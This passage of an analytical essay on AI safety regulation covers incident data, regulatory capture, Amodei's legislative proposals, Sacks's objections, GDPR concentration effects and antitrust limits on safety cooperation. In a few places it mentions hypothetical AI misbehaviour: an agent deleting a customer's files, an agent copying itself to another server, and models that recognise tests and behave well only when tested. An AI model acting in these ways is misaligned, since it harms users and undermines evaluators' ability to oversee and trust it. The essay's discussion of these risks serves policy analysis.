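The biggest difference is that AI has no long record of accidents that researchers can count. Rose's main data contain about 980 airline accidents, and the effect of profits was still only borderline significant. If 12 AI developers each had serious accidents as often as one of her airlines, about 1.35 a year, there would be only about 49 accidents after three years. An estimate based on them would be roughly four and a half times as uncertain as hers, so the study could easily miss an effect several times larger than the one she found.

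The accidents would also have to be comparable and hard to hide. An airline can't conceal a crash, so Rose trusted the accident data more than the incident reports. International flights had only 1 to 5 per cent as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights, probably in part because airlines could more easily leave those incidents unreported. She also noted that careful airlines may report more of their incidents. Most reports of AI incidents have the same weakness, and a developer may never learn that its model helped with an attack.

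Even a complete count of small AI incidents might be of little use for predicting catastrophes. Hausman assumed that reactors with more malfunctions also had a higher risk of disaster, which is plausible because engineers understand how one fault leads to another. Nobody has shown which AI incidents are early signs of something worse. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's files may or may not have the same underlying fault as one that copies itself to another server. People in aviation could also learn from crashes that killed hundreds of people, but the worst AI accident might be too large to learn from in that way.

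Frontier AI models also have no settled pass mark. Cars are held to a fixed limit on unready indicators, so Bennett and colleagues could detect leniency by comparing pass rates. A rising pass rate on an AI developer's own tests could mean safer models, easier tests or models that recognise when they are being tested. Unlike a mechanic who knowingly cheats by clearing a car's fault codes, a developer could publish a misleading result in good faith.

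AI inspectors will need time to gain experience. Aviation and nuclear officials can watch the same types of aircraft and reactor for decades, while AI developers replace their models every few months. An inspector who finds an unguarded saw can tell the owner to fit a guard, but one who finds that a model behaves well only during tests may have no proven repair to demand, and would have to decide whether to keep the model off the market.

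## Do safety rules favour large developers, and does that make AI safer?

Audits, reports and inspections cost money, and large developers can afford them more easily than small ones. If following a rule costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20 per cent for a startup with $50 million. Critics suspect that large developers support safety rules partly because the rules would drive out smaller competitors. Even if that is true, the rules could make AI safer, since an industry with fewer developers might be less dangerous.

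### How a company can gain from being regulated

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want. This is now called regulatory capture, and it happens because a few companies with a lot at stake will lobby harder than a large public that loses little per person. If a rule takes $10 from each of ten million customers and divides the money between five companies, each company gains $20 million, but hardly any customer will write to a politician about $10. Stigler thought that one of the things industries wanted most was control over which new companies could enter their markets. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not admitted a new major carrier since 1938.

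Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain even from a rule that raises its own costs, provided that the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose the $10 million rule forces the startup to close, and customers who spend $25 million a year move to the large developer. If half of that is profit, the large developer earns $12.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than the rule costs it.

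That is a trivial sum for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The company would gain far more if cheap competitors had been holding down its prices. If it could charge 2 per cent more once they had gone, without losing customers, it would earn an extra $1 billion a year. It would therefore gain most from excluding rivals that offer nearly the same product for much less, such as the makers of good open-weight models.

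However, Stigler did not think that regulation always favours the largest companies. He noted that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulators often treat them generously. The revenue thresholds in the American state laws might be an example.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out five elements that he thinks federal AI legislation should contain. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

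- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
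- For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to build the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop a developer from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not kept up. Amodei leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency.

The law would apply only to frontier companies. Amodei also wants states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits.

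David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious". He was mainly criticising a draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had been promoting in Congress. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his claim that the bill would regulate models trained with more than 10^25 operations, whereas leading models use about 10^27. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes his warning that a startup adapting an open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

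A rough calculation supports his concern about the threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10^27 costs about $1.4 billion. Many startups can raise $14 million. If computing became 30 per cent cheaper each year, the smaller run would cost about $2.3 million after five years, so a fixed threshold would cover more companies over time.

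Lawmakers can deal with most of this by adding a revenue test. California's $500 million threshold would spare the $50 million startup the heavier duties, even if it trained a very large model. Anthropic has answered accusations of capture by pointing to the exemptions for smaller developers in bills it has supported, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Companies that adapt other people's models also get some relief under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, because they generally take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

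Sacks wrote in October that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He and Amodei are therefore closer on which companies the rules should cover than their language suggests. But no exemption would address Sacks's other objection. In August, he compared federal testing to the DMV and predicted that models would wait in a queue for approval, as new drugs do, while China moved ahead.

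Other critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

### Telling self-interest from sincerity

A company can support shared limits out of self-interest without wanting to harm its competitors. An executive in the kind of losing race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe could sincerely fear the technology and also expect regulation to be good for business.

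Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports a similar argument from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They defend competition, partly because it prevents any one company from becoming too powerful, but want common standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

Knowing which rules a company supports is more useful than knowing whether it supports regulation. American lobbying disclosures show how much a company spends and which bills it lobbies on, but not what wording it asks for. Draft bills do, and Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a much weaker proposal than the one in Amodei's essay. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths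 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

| Evidence | Suggests a search for advantage | Suggests concern about safety | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the rules cover | Small competitors too | Developers of the most dangerous models | It has backed bills that exempt small developers, but Sacks says its draft starts at 10^25 operations |
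| Burden on the company itself | Light | Heavy enough to delay its own models | Narrow blocking powers in the draft; a waiting period in the essay |
| Stricter state laws | Congress should override them | States should keep them | The draft would override some; the essay would mostly let states go further |
| Conduct without a law | It waits for others | It accepts costs alone | It delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

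The record is mixed. The draft fits capture theory better than the essay does, but the essay came after the backlash. During the backlash, Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. We can't tell whether the company changed its mind or its lobbyists had always asked for less than its chief executive wanted. The wording the lobbyists ask for next should be better evidence than either document.

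Safety advocates say the draft does too little to stop a dangerous model, while other critics say it is a barrier to startups. Both could be right if the duties were mostly paperwork, but otherwise rules that weak would probably not be much of a barrier. The draft's evaluators would not need a licence and could be paid by the developers they assess. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price, as the garages in New York did.

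OhmyNews points to the timing of Amodei's essay, which appeared as Google's Gemini 4 was catching up with Claude. A company that is losing its lead has a reason to want everyone to slow down. But Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, before Google announced Gemini 4, so competition from Gemini 4 can't explain why he first took that position.

OpenAI's positions are harder to interpret. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, backs both the bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which safety advocates prefer to Anthropic's draft, and a Senate proposal that senators were still negotiating in September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quotes him as saying, "Whatever we can get through." According to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they were considering government audits and a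 duty to take reasonable precautions, but also a block on some state laws. Because these terms were unsettled, Lehane's support for the proposal is weak evidence of which ones OpenAI wants.

### Concentration after Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on whether costly technology rules favour large companies comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google's and Facebook's shares grew.

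The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. Google and its competitors all lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its market share rose.

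The effect on small app developers may have been larger. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared, which they attribute to GDPR, and that the number of new apps fell by half. These estimates depend heavily on timing, so they are less reliable if something else changed in the app store around the same time.

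GDPR imposed most of its duties on companies of every size, so these studies are a better guide to an AI law without a revenue threshold than to California's. They also suggest that an exemption might not protect small companies. Websites chose which suppliers to drop, and they may have kept well-known ones because those seemed legally safer. A hospital might similarly prefer an AI developer that has passed an official audit to one that is exempt from auditing.

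### Would fewer developers be safer?

The best argument that concentration improves safety comes from the racing models, in which fewer competitors usually make a disaster less likely. Officials can also inspect three companies more thoroughly than thirty.

However, only companies that might win the race affect the risk in these models. A rule that bankrupts startups with $50 million in revenue leaves the leading developers racing as before. The costs that worry Sacks could therefore concentrate the industry while barely improving safety. Even if regulation drove out two of the five racers in the toy model, the chance of disaster would fall only from 28.6 to 25 per cent. The enforced speed limit in the earlier example reduced it to 10 per cent with all five still competing.

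The effect of concentration also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each developer has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of making a mistake that is catastrophic by itself, such as releasing a model that helps someone start a pandemic. With ten developers, the chance of at least one such mistake is 9.6 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent for a single, equally careful developer.

Now suppose the harm comes from customers depending on a faulty model, and that it grows with the square of the developer's market share because hospitals, banks and power companies all fail together. One developer with the whole market then causes ten times as much expected harm as ten developers with a tenth each do in total. This advantage disappears if the ten developers use similar methods and their models share the same flaws.

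A dominant developer would also be harder to discipline. Customers can't punish carelessness by leaving if they have no alternative, and a regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model that the government relies on. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a deal within hours. Having such an alternative would also make an order to withdraw an unsafe model more credible. So although concentration makes inspection easier, it may make enforcement harder, especially since a dominant company can afford more lobbying.

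Amodei thinks it also helps to have a careful company in front, because the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company". He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks the benefit isn't worth the acceleration, because he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate".

### The gap left by exempting small developers

Exempting small companies protects competition but leaves a gap if one of them builds a dangerous model. Open-weight models make this worse, because their developers can't withdraw them after release. Mozilla estimates that these models trail the leading ones by little more than four months. If that's right, rules for frontier companies may at most delay the general availability of a new danger by about that long. The delay could still be valuable if governments and software companies used it to prepare defences.

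Amodei's answer is partly to stop competitors from catching up. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he wants export controls on chips, stronger security for model weights and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on a better model's answers. These measures might slow Chinese developers that American safety law can't easily reach. They would also protect Anthropic's lead, so they again serve both safety and commercial interests.

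Lowering the compute threshold would close part of the gap, but would impose the costs that Sacks describes on many companies whose models are harmless. It might be better to require only the most important duties from small developers. Wilson estimates that a good set of pre-release tests would cost $235,000, or about 0.5 per cent of the $50 million startup's revenue, compared with 20 per cent for the $10 million rule. Tests of newer models may cost more, but the government could pay for them. Lawmakers could then require annual audits and embedded evaluators only at large companies, but require tests for any highly capable model that was about to become impossible to withdraw.

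### Can competitors agree to be careful?

Developers could also agree on common limits without waiting for Congress. But American antitrust law treats many agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal, and a joint decision to postpone new models could look like one. A safety motive is not always a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

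Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of cooperation between companies, because companies can also cooperate to avoid improvements. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to reduce emissions further than the law required, but agreed not to compete by using it. A similar agreement among AI developers would prevent them from competing on safety.

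Amodei wants governments to grant limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Lehane said in September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and didn't need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one and compared them to "moat digging". Some smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption would strengthen the industry's largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

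Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they could be talking about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably exchange warnings about a security flaw without restricting competition. Agreeing to delay models is much riskier, and lawyers disagree about it. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether a joint slowdown for safety should count as ordinary cooperation or need special protection.

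Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, says it would allow AI companies to share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to steal data. Bloomberg's unnamed source said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports only an attempt to include it.

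As described, the exemption would help one developer learn from another's accident, which is useful if their models share flaws. It would not clearly protect an agreement to pause, or the sharing of release dates that such an agreement would require. It might also reduce developers' incentive to be the first to investigate a danger, since rivals would get the results without doing the work.

A law that required every frontier developer to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not colluding. It would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement. However, President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI.
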